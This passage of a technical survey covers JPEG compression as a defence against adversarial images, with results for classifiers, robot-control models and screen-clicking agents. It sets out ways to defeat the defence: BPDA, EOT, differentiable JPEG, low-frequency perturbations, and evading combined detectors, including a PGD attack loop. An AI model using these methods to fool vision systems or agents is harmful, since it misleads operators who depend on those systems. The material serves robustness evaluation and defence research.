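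*DRIFT* (2026) tests JPEG on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The attack adds a patch to the image instead of changing every pixel slightly. At quality 75 and above, the attack still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two sets of tasks and 38% to 94% on a third. Below a quality of about 50 to 60, success on all three fell to between 0% and 12%. libjpeg's default quality of 75 would have given little protection on the first two sets.

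### What an unaware attack can establish

JPEG prevents some errors on attacked inputs and causes others on clean ones, so its value depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a share π of inputs are attacked. If compression raises accuracy by G on attacked inputs and lowers it by L on clean ones, it reduces the total number of errors only if

π > L / (L + G)

On OS-Atlas, the loss on clean screenshots, L, is 4.95 percentage points. Untargeted attack success fell by 55.5 points among the 84.2% of tasks that the model could complete, so G is about 46.7 points across all tasks. Compression would therefore reduce errors only if more than about 10% of screenshots were attacked. On UGround, where L is 0.8 points, the threshold is about 1.6%. An operator might still accept more ordinary errors to prevent a few malicious clicks, since a click on a payment button can do more harm than a click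 on empty space.

This calculation assumes that the attacker continues to ignore compression. That is realistic for an attacker who reuses images made for another system or never tests them under the target system's operating conditions. The published results support using JPEG against such attacks, although the benefit ranges from a modest reduction in attack success to near-complete protection.

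These results are not an upper limit on how often a more careful attacker could succeed. Anyone can run JPEG, so an attacker with access to a similar model can check which adversarial images still work after compression and use only those. On OS-Atlas, almost one in five of the untargeted attacks still worked, even though Ran and Zhao had done nothing to make them survive compression.

An attacker can also account for compression when designing the perturbation. In *DRIFT*, doing so raised the attack's success rate at JPEG quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%, which was still much lower than with no defence.

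## Attacks computed through the preprocessing step

To design a perturbation that survives JPEG compression, an attacker needs to know how changes to the original image affect the classifier's loss after compression. The gradient normally provides this information, but JPEG's rounding step makes it zero. The attacker can still design the perturbation by replacing the zero gradient with an approximation.

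### Why rounding stops an ordinary gradient attack

Let z = g(x) be the image that the classifier receives after compression and decompression. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image is

∇ₓJ(f(g(x)), y) = (∂g/∂x)ᵀ ∇_z J(f(z), y)

The second factor is the gradient of the undefended classifier, computed at the compressed image. The first describes how the compressed image responds to a tiny change in the original. With a step of 16, DCT coefficients of 154 and 154.001 both round to 160. The derivative of rounding is therefore zero everywhere except halfway between two multiples of the step, where the output jumps and has no derivative. Because the first factor is zero, the whole gradient is zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point.

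*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which perturbs photographs to prevent their use in deepfakes, confirms this at JPEG qualities of 50, 75 and 90. The gradient through standard JPEG was exactly zero at every pixel. Setting the derivative of rounding to 1 made the gradient non-zero at every pixel.

But a zero derivative means only that extremely small changes have no effect, and an attacker can change pixels by whole grey levels. Brightening the block by 1.75 grey levels raises the coefficient of 154 by 14, which takes it to the next rounding boundary at 168. The graph of the rounding function is a staircase with flat treads and an overall slope of 1, which is why rounding does not shrink perturbations on average. The attacker needs this overall slope rather than the derivative, which is zero on each tread.

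### BPDA: real JPEG forwards, the identity backwards

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to supply that slope. At reasonable qualities, JPEG returns an image close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x. They therefore replace ∂g/∂x with the derivative of the identity function, which is the identity matrix:

∇ₓJ(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z J(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

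This argument is heuristic, because two functions can have similar values but very different derivatives, as a staircase and a straight line do. The approximation still works because the attacker takes many steps of finite size, so the overall slope matters more than the slope at a point. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that each gradient is imperfect but found that the errors average out over many steps.

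Combined with PGD, the attack is a short loop:

```
x′ = x
repeat up to T times:
    z  = JPEG(x′)                     (real compression and decompression)
    if f(z) predicts a wrong class: stop and return x′
    G  = gradient of J(f(z), y) with respect to z
    x′ = x′ + α · sign(G)
    clip x′ to within ε of x and to valid pixel values
```

For example, take a greyscale image block with an average coefficient of 154, compressed at quality 50. Suppose that brightening the block raises the classifier's loss, so G is positive at all 64 pixels, and that α is one grey level. Each step then raises the average coefficient by 8 and leaves the other 63 coefficients unchanged.

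| Steps taken | Coefficient before rounding | Coefficient after rounding | Average brightness the classifier receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 154 | 160 | 148 |
| 1 | 162 | 160 | 148 |
| 2 | 170 | 176 | 150 |

The first step does not change what the classifier receives. An attack that used the true gradient would not have taken that step. BPDA takes a second step in the same direction, which moves the coefficient across the boundary.

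The real compression has to stay in the forward pass. If the attacker used the identity function in both directions, the calculation would omit JPEG, and the attack would be the same as one computed without knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

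Any differentiable function that behaves roughly like the preprocessing step can serve as the stand-in, including a neural network trained to imitate it. The identity is the easiest choice. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a software library that provides it as a one-line wrapper and also includes a JPEG defence.

However, the identity approximates JPEG poorly at high frequencies, where rounding erases most small changes. BPDA with the identity computes gradients as if these changes survived, so the attacker wastes part of the perturbation budget on them.

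### EOT: averaging over random transformations

Some defences choose a transformation at random for each input, such as a random crop or a random JPEG quality. The gradient then depends on the draw, and a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over all the transformations t that the defence might choose. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

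∇ₓ E[J(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓJ(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

The random error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so ten draws reduce it by a factor of about three. If the transformations are also non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA for each draw. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) does this with ten draws per step against networks that label every pixel of an image. The attack removed the robustness that random transformations had seemed to add.

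The attacker doesn't need to try every possible transformation. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined rescales each image to one of 32 sizes, none smaller than the classifier's normal input, and pads it at a random position, which gives about 12,500 combinations. Its designers tested attacks on some of these combinations and said that attacking many more at once was "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce it to 0% within a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

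That strict rule matters because a randomised classifier sometimes makes a mistake by chance, and counting one such mistake as a successful attack would make the defence look weaker than it is. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that averaging a randomised defence's outputs over all draws gives a deterministic classifier, and argues that an evaluation should attack that average. For the defence in that paper, an average over 150 draws was stable enough.

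### Seven of nine defences at one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable, which the researchers called obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these defences completely and one partially. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

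One of the seven was Guo and colleagues' set of five input transformations. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping and BPDA with the identity against JPEG and bit-depth reduction. They combined the two against total variation minimisation and quilting, which are both random and non-differentiable. The perturbations had a normalised L2 size of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 130, that is a typical change of 1.3 grey levels.

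At this size, the strongest transformation had kept accuracy above 60% against attackers who did not account for it. The new attack reduced accuracy with this defence to 0%, and the classifier gave the attacker's randomly chosen target class every time. The paper does not give a separate result for JPEG, which had been one of the weaker transformations even against an unaware attacker.

Two of the other broken defences tried to move each input back onto the data manifold using a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. One had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, which BPDA reduced to 9%. The other was the one that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially, with a success rate of 45% on MNIST. They found adversarial digits that the generative model could itself produce, so even a perfect projection onto its manifold would have left them unchanged. The defence did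 better in practice only because its search for the nearest point on the manifold was imprecise.

### Signs that a defence only hides its gradients

A failed gradient attack can mean that the model is robust or that the gradient is useless. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest the second explanation:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack can do everything the one-step attack can, so it has probably become stuck.
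- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling within the budget, for example of 100,000 points, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

An attack that uses JPEG's true gradient immediately shows the third and fifth signs, because it never changes the image, however large the budget. Another of the nine defences, which replaced each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, showed the second sign in its own paper. Its accuracy was 80% under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves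 without the encoding.

These signs can reveal a bad evaluation, but their absence does not prove that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues say the signs may not cover every case. A poor stand-in for a non-differentiable step can also weaken an attack without making it fail outright. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) warns that, for this reason, non-differentiable transformations have made evaluations of randomised defences misleading.

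### A differentiable version of JPEG

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, had already attacked JPEG by a slightly different route. They wrote the whole codec as differentiable operations and changed only the rounding function:

r(u) = round(u) + (u − round(u))³

This function never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its derivative is 3(u − round(u))², which rises from 0 at whole numbers to 0.75 halfway between them. Unlike the identity, it therefore gives the most weight to coefficients near a rounding boundary, where a small change can alter the rounded value. For the coefficient of 154 in the example above, u is 9.625 and the derivative is 0.42. The function still jumps at each boundary, but the gradient on either side now points towards or away from the jump, depending on which helps the attack.

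Shin and Song used this approximation in both directions to compute the attack, then tested the images with a real JPEG encoder. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack computed for a single quality often failed at others, so they also computed gradients for four versions of the system at once: no compression, and qualities of 75, 50 and 25. If Lᵢ is the loss for version i, its gradient has the weight

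wᵢ = 1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

A version with a low loss, which the perturbation does not yet fool, gets a larger weight. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's target class under iterated FGSM with a budget of 7/255.

| Attack computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
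| All four versions | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate up to 691 times as high as the baseline, which compares the 69.1% in the bottom right corner with the 0.1% at the top of the same column. On 1,000 images, 0.1% is a single success, so a second would have halved the ratio. At quality 75 the ratio is about nine. The increase from 0.1% to 69.1% describes the result better than the ratio does, and it is still a serious failure of the defence.

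### When an attack fits only one quality

Changing the JPEG quality moves the rounding boundaries. Raising an average coefficient from 167 to 169 moves it across a boundary at quality 50, but at quality 75 both values round to 168 and the perturbation disappears. An attack fitted closely to one set of boundaries can therefore lose much of its effect under another.

*Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) states that an adversarial example made for quality 50 will fail at quality 75, but Shin and Song's results are mixed. Their untargeted attack for quality 50, with a budget of 3/255, reduced accuracy to 0.6% at that quality and 6.5% at quality 75, so it transferred well to weaker compression. At quality 25, accuracy was 45.9%, slightly higher than under an attack that ignored JPEG. Their targeted attacks were more specialised. One made for quality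 75, with a budget of 9/255, succeeded 94.6% of the time at that quality but only 6.0% at quality 50.

Even a small difference between the JPEG quality an attack assumes and the quality the target uses can matter when the attack keeps its perturbation as small as possible. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (2025) added a differentiable JPEG with a fixed quality to the C&W attack. This modified attack succeeded on 66.4% of images at quality 80, but on only 13.1% at quality 70 and 11.5% at quality 90. The paper's own method, which queries the target system once per image and searches for the best quality to attack, succeeded on 64% to 66% of images at all three qualities, but its average distortion was nearly 80% larger.

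Shin and Song's combined attack avoids the problem at the JPEG qualities it includes, but they tested it only at those qualities, so their results do not show how well it works at others, such as 60.

### How accurate the stand-ins have become

Later researchers have made differentiable JPEG more faithful to the real codec. According to *Differentiable JPEG* (2024), earlier versions left out several details that its own version includes, such as the limits on pixel values and quantisation steps, and the rounding of those steps. On average, its version matches real JPEG 3.47 decibels more closely than the best earlier one, which reduces the typical pixel error by about a third. For strong compression, the gain is as much as 9.51 decibels, which reduces the error by about two-thirds.

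In an example image from Reich (2023), *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, the improvement is much larger at quality 1 than at quality 50. At quality 50, Shin and Song's version matched real JPEG to 43.13 decibels and the new one to 43.25, both errors of less than two grey levels. At quality 1, the figures were 18.05 and 36.39 decibels, or errors of about 32 and 4 grey levels. Few defenders would choose quality 1, because it destroys most of the image. Shin and Song's 2017 approximation was already close at ordinary qualities, so its remaining inaccuracy gives a defender little protection. An attacker who wants no error in the forward pass can run the real codec there, as in BPDA.

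### Perturbations restricted to low frequencies

An attacker can also avoid modelling JPEG and put the perturbation where compression does least damage. Shaham and colleagues derived a general form of this attack. If the columns of D are the patterns that a defence keeps, the attacker replaces the gradient with its projection onto them:

D Dᵀ ∇ₓJ

When the columns are principal components, this is the same idea as confining a perturbation to the leading components to evade a PCA detector. Using low-frequency waves as the columns instead produces a smooth perturbation that is likely to survive JPEG compression.

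Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, measured how this restriction affects the attack. They applied the DCT to the whole image instead of to blocks, and allowed the C&W attack to use only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which left 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions. The attack still succeeded on every image against an undefended ResNet-50, with a typical pixel change of 2.1 grey levels, compared with 1.3 without the restriction. It succeeded on 95.5% of images when limited to the lowest sixteenth of the frequencies, and on 56% when limited to the lowest thirty-second.

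In a 224 by 224 image, the lowest eighth of the frequencies are waves at least 16 pixels long, twice the width of a JPEG block. Within one block, such a wave is close to a constant or a gentle slope, so it mainly affects the lowest few coefficients. These have some of the smallest quantisation steps at every quality setting, so the attacker does not need to know which setting is used.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger also tested the idea against JPEG at quality 75, with an attacker who saw only whether the predicted label was correct and knew nothing about the defence. They used the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original by random steps, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. With ordinary random noise, the attack made no progress against JPEG in 30,000 queries. With low-frequency noise, it reduced the perturbation to a typical change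 of about 8 grey levels. The result was similar for bit-depth reduction. An attacker can therefore break JPEG without a gradient, but may need thousands of queries for each image and a larger perturbation than a white-box attacker would.

Smoothing helps less when compression is strong. In *Improving the JPEG-Resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) shrank the image to half its size before each attack step and enlarged it afterwards. They made the adversarial images with one face-recognition model and tested them on others. The table shows how often one of those other models mistook the attacker for the chosen victim.

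| Compression | Iterated FGSM | With smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.3% | 56.3% |
| Quality 75 | 35.3% | 54.4% |
| Quality 50 | 31.1% | 49.0% |
| Quality 25 | 22.9% | 33.9% |

Smoothing raised the success rate even without compression, so part of the gain comes from better transfer between models. At quality 75, the smoothed attack kept 97% of its uncompressed success rate and the ordinary attack kept 88%. At quality 25, both kept only about 60%.

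Shaham and colleagues found that JPEG worked best of their six filters against both the projected gradient and BPDA. But they ran each attack for only one FGSM step. BPDA needs many steps to average out its errors, and taking the sign of a smooth gradient puts high frequencies back into the perturbation. Their ranking therefore compares the filters under weak attacks, so it does not conflict with the 0% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues reached.

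### The defender's case

These attacks assume the attacker knows the JPEG quality, which may not be true for a real system. But there are only 100 possible values, and an attacker can design the perturbation to work for several at once or keep it in the low frequencies. Some systems also reveal the setting. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, uploaded images to Facebook, downloaded them again and read the quantisation tables from the files. Most had a quality of 92. This would not work against a classifier that compresses its inputs internally and returns only a label, where the attacker would have to infer the quality from the labels.

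An attacker can't read secret random choices from a file in advance, but EOT requires only their distribution. Guo and colleagues considered randomness "particularly crucial" to strong defences. Das and colleagues, in *SHIELD*, choose one of four JPEG qualities at random for each 8 by 8 block, which gives 4⁷⁸⁴ possible versions of a 224 by 224 image. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested three randomised preprocessing defences, including cropping and rescaling, and defeated all of them with BPDA and EOT.

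Randomness can help an attacker who can try again. If an adversarial image fools the classifier on 10% of draws, submitting it 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one success, whereas a deterministic system would give the same answer every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) shows that this can make a defence more vulnerable, and recommends avoiding randomness where possible.

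Keeping more of the design secret might help more. Athalye and colleagues concede that quilting, for example, may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the process, which their own attack used. They still argue that a convincing test should at least give the attacker the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model.

Defenders also argue that these attacks require a lot of computation. BPDA adds one compression to each step, and EOT multiplies the work by the number of draws, so 100 steps with ten draws each require 1,000 gradients per image. Athalye and colleagues reject this as a measure of security, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Their argument is convincing when the attacker has a copy of the model, but less so when the attacker has to send thousands of queries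 to someone else's service, because the operator can limit the queries or notice the pattern.

Compression can also force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. In Shin and Song's tests, compression at quality 25 lowered it from 70.7% to 60.2%. Against their combined attack with a budget of 3/255, accuracy was 10.6% at that quality, compared with 1.0% without compression.

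## Retraining, randomness, combined defences and learned compression

Plain JPEG compression fails against an attacker who accounts for it, and stronger compression makes ordinary images harder to classify. Researchers have tried to strengthen the defence by retraining the classifier on compressed images, varying the compression at random, redesigning the quantisation steps and replacing JPEG with neural networks. Others have combined several weak defences. Most of these methods did well in their designers' tests, where the attacker usually did not know about the defence.

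### Retraining on compressed images

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, varied the JPEG quality from 100 down to 20 on CIFAR-10 and a German collection of road signs in 43 classes. Both sets contain small images, and they rescaled the road signs to 48 by 48 pixels. They attacked small convolutional networks with FGSM and DeepFool, and the attacks did not account for compression.

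Stronger compression reversed more of the attacks at first, but past a certain point errors rose again, which the researchers attributed partly to JPEG's own artefacts. Low-quality compression reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on the road signs, probably because the CIFAR-10 images are smaller. An 8 by 8 block covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image but only a thirty-sixth of a road sign.

JPEG compression at quality 100, which barely rounds the coefficients, gave most of the benefit against DeepFool on CIFAR-10. JPEG still halves the colour resolution at that setting, so Das and colleagues suggested that DeepFool mainly changes colour. DeepFool also stops as soon as the label changes, so small changes to its examples can easily undo the attack.

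They retrained the network on compressed images to make it tolerate stronger compression, and called this retraining "vaccination". They started from the original weights and trained on images of quality 100, then continued from the new weights at quality 90, and so on down to 20, which gave nine networks. Of these, the network for quality 20 had the highest accuracy on images of quality 20 and the lowest on images of quality 100.

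The full defence compresses each input at all nine qualities and has every network classify every version. Its prediction is the class with the most of the 81 votes.

| Images | Attack | Original network | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, about 5 grey levels | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Road signs | None | 97.8% | 98.6% |
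| Road signs | FGSM, about 20 grey levels | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Road signs | DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

The adversarial images in this table were made for the original network, so the ensemble had the advantages of both compression and different weights, and the results do not separate the two. Das and colleagues also attacked each of the networks individually and found that most of the others still did well, but they did not attack the whole ensemble at once. They suggested that if an attacker learned which JPEG qualities the ensemble used, the defender could quickly build another with different ones.

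### SHIELD: a random quality for every block

The same group extended the idea to full-sized ImageNet photographs in *SHIELD*. Das and colleagues kept only four retrained networks, for qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, and took a majority vote. Before classification, SHIELD compresses each 8 by 8 block at one of these four qualities, chosen at random. Using four votes instead of 64 lowered accuracy under FGSM by between 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points.

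| Defence | No attack | C&W | DeepFool | Iterated FGSM, 4 grey levels | FGSM, 4 grey levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

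The abstract reports that the group's methods eliminate up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of gray-box attacks. Both figures are for DeepFool, and the 98% comes from plain JPEG at quality 100, not SHIELD. DeepFool lowered accuracy by 65.8 percentage points. Plain JPEG recovered 64.6 of those points, while SHIELD recovered 62.1.

The C&W and DeepFool perturbations had less than a twentieth of the L2 norm of the iterated FGSM ones. Even the mildest compression removed nearly all of their effect, so SHIELD's stronger compression only reduced accuracy. SHIELD was more useful against the larger FGSM perturbations, where it was 3 to 4 points better than the best single JPEG quality. In all of these tests, the attacker had the original network's weights but did not know about the compression or the retraining.

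Five of SHIELD's eight designers later helped to test it against better-informed attackers. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, had to deal with three obstacles to a gradient attack. They replaced JPEG's rounding with Shin and Song's smooth approximation and the majority vote with an average of the networks' logits. For the random qualities, they averaged over the four possible values. The attack therefore works on

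(1/16) Σ_M Σ_q Z_M(JPEG(x, q))

where M runs over the four networks, q over the four qualities, and Z_M is the logits of network M. Each term compresses the whole image at one quality, although SHIELD mixes qualities within an image. The approximation was good enough that the attacker could ignore the astronomical number of possible mixtures.

The attack used 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the largest in SHIELD's original tests. The target was always the class to which the network under attack assigned the lowest probability.

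| What the attacker has | Accuracy | Target class reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| The architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
| The architecture and full details of the defence, but no weights | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything, including all four networks' weights | 1.7% | 64.3% |

The larger budget cannot explain the drop to 1.7%, since an unaware attack with the same budget left accuracy at 38.1%. Keeping the weights secret prevented the attacker from choosing which wrong answer the defence gave, but the attacker could still cause errors. An attacker without the weights could train four similar networks and attack those, which reduced accuracy by about two-thirds. When the attacker had the weights of just one of SHIELD's own networks, accuracy fell to 20.3%.

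SHIELD's four networks started from the same weights and remained similar after retraining. Cornelius and colleagues trained them from scratch instead, which lowered the average cosine similarity between their weights from 0.64 to 0.42. The full attack then reached its target class 48.9% of the time instead of 64.3%. Accuracy was still only 2.2%, so greater diversity helped only against an attacker who needed a particular wrong answer.

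According to the appendix, Cornelius noticed that adversarial images that fooled a new implementation of SHIELD did not fool the public one. The public code also cropped each image to its centre, and the original attacks had not taken this into account. Further experiments showed that this accidental cropping contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness.

### Quantisation steps designed for a classifier

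Standard JPEG rounds low frequencies finely and high frequencies coarsely, which suits human vision. In *Feature Distillation*, Liu and colleagues designed a quantization table for classifiers. They measured how much each of the 64 DCT coefficients varied across clean images and assumed that the most variable ones matter most for classification. Their table uses a rounding step of 20 for the 15 most variable frequencies and 30 for the other 49.

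Compared with JPEG at quality 50, this rounds the block average slightly more coarsely (a step of 20 instead of 16) and the highest frequency much more finely (30 instead of 99). It therefore removes more of a low-frequency perturbation while keeping more fine detail.

The one-pass form of the defence applies the new table to each incoming image. In the two-pass form, the camera also compresses the image with the same table before an attacker can alter it. That first compression rounds each coefficient to a multiple of its step, so the later pass can completely remove small changes by rounding.

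Against six attacks designed without regard to the defence, the network correctly classified an average of 56% of adversarial ImageNet images with the one-pass form, 91% with the two-pass form, and 21% with JPEG at quality 90. Clean accuracy was 68.5% with either form, compared with 69.5% without a defence. Image quilting and total variation minimisation did about as well as the one-pass form on adversarial images, but they reduced clean accuracy more and took over 30 seconds per image instead of 0.16.

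The two-pass result depends on the attacker acting between the two compressions, so it doesn't cover someone who puts a sticker on a road sign before either one. Even an attacker who acts in between can overcome the rounding with a large enough change. Brightening a block by two grey levels raises its average coefficient by 16, which is more than half of the 20-point step, so the change survives.

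Liu and colleagues tested only the one-pass form against BPDA, with the identity function as the stand-in. They used Inception-v3 and 100 attack steps.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature Distillation | 77% | 10% |
| Feature Distillation, steps doubled | 76% | 42% |
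| Feature Distillation, steps tripled | 74% | 60% |

Feature Distillation clearly offers a better trade-off than JPEG in this test. Its robustness is less clear, because the identity function approximates coarse rounding less well than fine rounding. The rise from 10% to 60% could therefore reflect a weaker attack as well as a stronger defence. JPEG's 34% at quality 20 is a reason for caution, because Cornelius and colleagues broke an ensemble that included that quality by using a smooth approximation of the rounding.

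### Adding random distortion

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) compared Feature Distillation with five other preprocessing defences, including JPEG, total variation minimisation and SHIELD's random compression. The tests used 100 ImageNet images and an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. After 50 rounds of BPDA, accuracy was about 40% with Feature Distillation and below 5% with each of the other five.

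They then tried to defeat BPDA by violating its main assumption, that the processed image closely resembles the original. Their method divides the image into a grid, stretches or squeezes each cell by a random amount, and also applies Feature Distillation. People and classifiers can still recognise the object, but its pixels have moved, so an attack that treats the process as the identity function assigns gradients to the wrong pixels.

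Against BPDA combined with EOT, this defence kept 58% accuracy. The attacker reached the chosen target class only 7% of the time.

A simpler attack did much better than the combination of BPDA and EOT. The random distortion is differentiable, so the attacker can average its exact gradient over many random draws while ignoring Feature Distillation. The attacker then checks whether each resulting image still fools the network after Feature Distillation. This attack reached its target 40% of the time after 50 rounds, when the combination was still below 10%. After 10,000 rounds, it reached its target 90% of the time and accuracy was 8%.

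The attack that took the whole defence into account seems to have been poor, because an attack that ignored half of the defence beat it. The 58% is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A more direct attack would use the exact gradient for the distortion and an approximation only for the rounding.

Qiu and colleagues considered the successful attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours, but half of the attacks succeeded within 59 rounds. Strengthening the Feature Distillation step raised that number to 538, and strengthening it again raised it to more than 10,000. These stronger versions slow an attacker who ignores Feature Distillation, but an attacker with a better approximation of it might need far fewer rounds.

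### Several weak detectors together

Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested combining imperfect detectors, hoping that an attacker would have to change the image more to evade all of them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Adversarial Example Defenses* on three combined defences, none of which included the PCA detector.

Feature squeezing classifies three versions of each image: the original, one with fewer colour levels, and one smoothed with a median filter. It flags the image as adversarial if the class probabilities differ too much between versions. Reducing the colour levels should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. The designers reported that the detector correctly identified 99.7% of inputs as adversarial or legitimate in a test where half were adversarial and the attacker didn't know about the detector.

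An informed attacker evaded the defence on every image. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbations that He et al. needed, with two colour levels for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colour levels only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, evading the combined detector took a smaller change than defeating colour reduction alone. The combination did not make the attacker's task easier. The detector requires the class probabilities to match before and after colour reduction, so an example that evades it will nearly always fool the classifier at the reduced number of colours too. The 0.945 for colour reduction alone was therefore probably an overestimate from a weak search. That attack had no gradient through the colour rounding and only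 checked after each step whether the rounded image was misclassified.

The evading CIFAR-10 images even looked more normal than the originals. Their average disagreement score was 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean images.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently. Two were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, one from the image and the other from the classifier's hidden features. The third measured how close an input's hidden features were to those of the training images. The combination rejected an input if any of the three flagged it.

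The attack treats rejection as one more class. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits F₁, …, F_N, and detector j flags an input when its score Dⱼ(x) is above zero. Let D(x) be the highest of the three scores. The attacker defines an extra logit

F_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max{F₁(x), …, F_N(x)}

If any detector flags the input, D(x) is positive and the extra logit is larger than all the others, as long as the largest of those others is positive. An ordinary C&W attack that gives a wrong class a higher logit than all N others, including the rejection class, therefore fools the classifier and evades all three detectors at once.

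On CIFAR-10, this raised the necessary L2 norm from 0.11 to 0.18. Hendrycks and Gimpel were right that the changes would have to be larger, but a perturbation of this size is still imperceptible. Combining detectors can also considerably increase false positives. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean images and their mistakes were independent, the combination would flag 14%.

Combining defences works best when their failures are unrelated, but these detectors shared weaknesses. Examples made to evade only the detector that examines the image also evaded the feature-distance detector 96% of the time and the hidden-feature network 43% of the time. According to He and colleagues, a better-chosen combination might still work.

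### Codecs that learn from images

A learned codec replaces JPEG's fixed transform with neural networks. An encoder network turns the image into a small set of numbers, rounding reduces the information in them, and a decoder network rebuilds the image. Training balances file size against distortion, the difference between the rebuilt image and the original.

Some developers also train codecs for realism, meaning that the rebuilt images as a group should be hard to distinguish from natural photographs. A codec with high realism can invent plausible detail. If it has discarded the exact texture of some leaves, for example, the decoder fills in another leaf-like texture. Used as a defence, such a codec could replace the perturbation with ordinary detail and avoid artefacts that confuse the classifier.

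In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) compared JPEG at quality 25 with two learned codecs. HiFiC is trained for realism and ELIC mainly for low distortion. The test images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table shows accuracy under iterated FGSM with a budget of 8/255 for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

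| Classifier | Codec | Attacker ignores the codec | Attacker uses gradients through the codec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | JPEG | 98.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ELIC | 98.1% | 29.3% |
| ResNet-50 | HiFiC | 96.2% | 20.1% |
| Transformer | JPEG | 56.5% | 4.1% |
| Transformer | ELIC | 96.8% | 19.6% |
| Transformer | HiFiC | 98.4% | 8.0% |

Without a codec, accuracy was 4.0% and 0.6%. The learned codecs helped most clearly on the transformer when the attacker did not account for them. All three codecs did badly against an attacker who knew about them, and HiFiC was no better than JPEG on the ResNet in that case.

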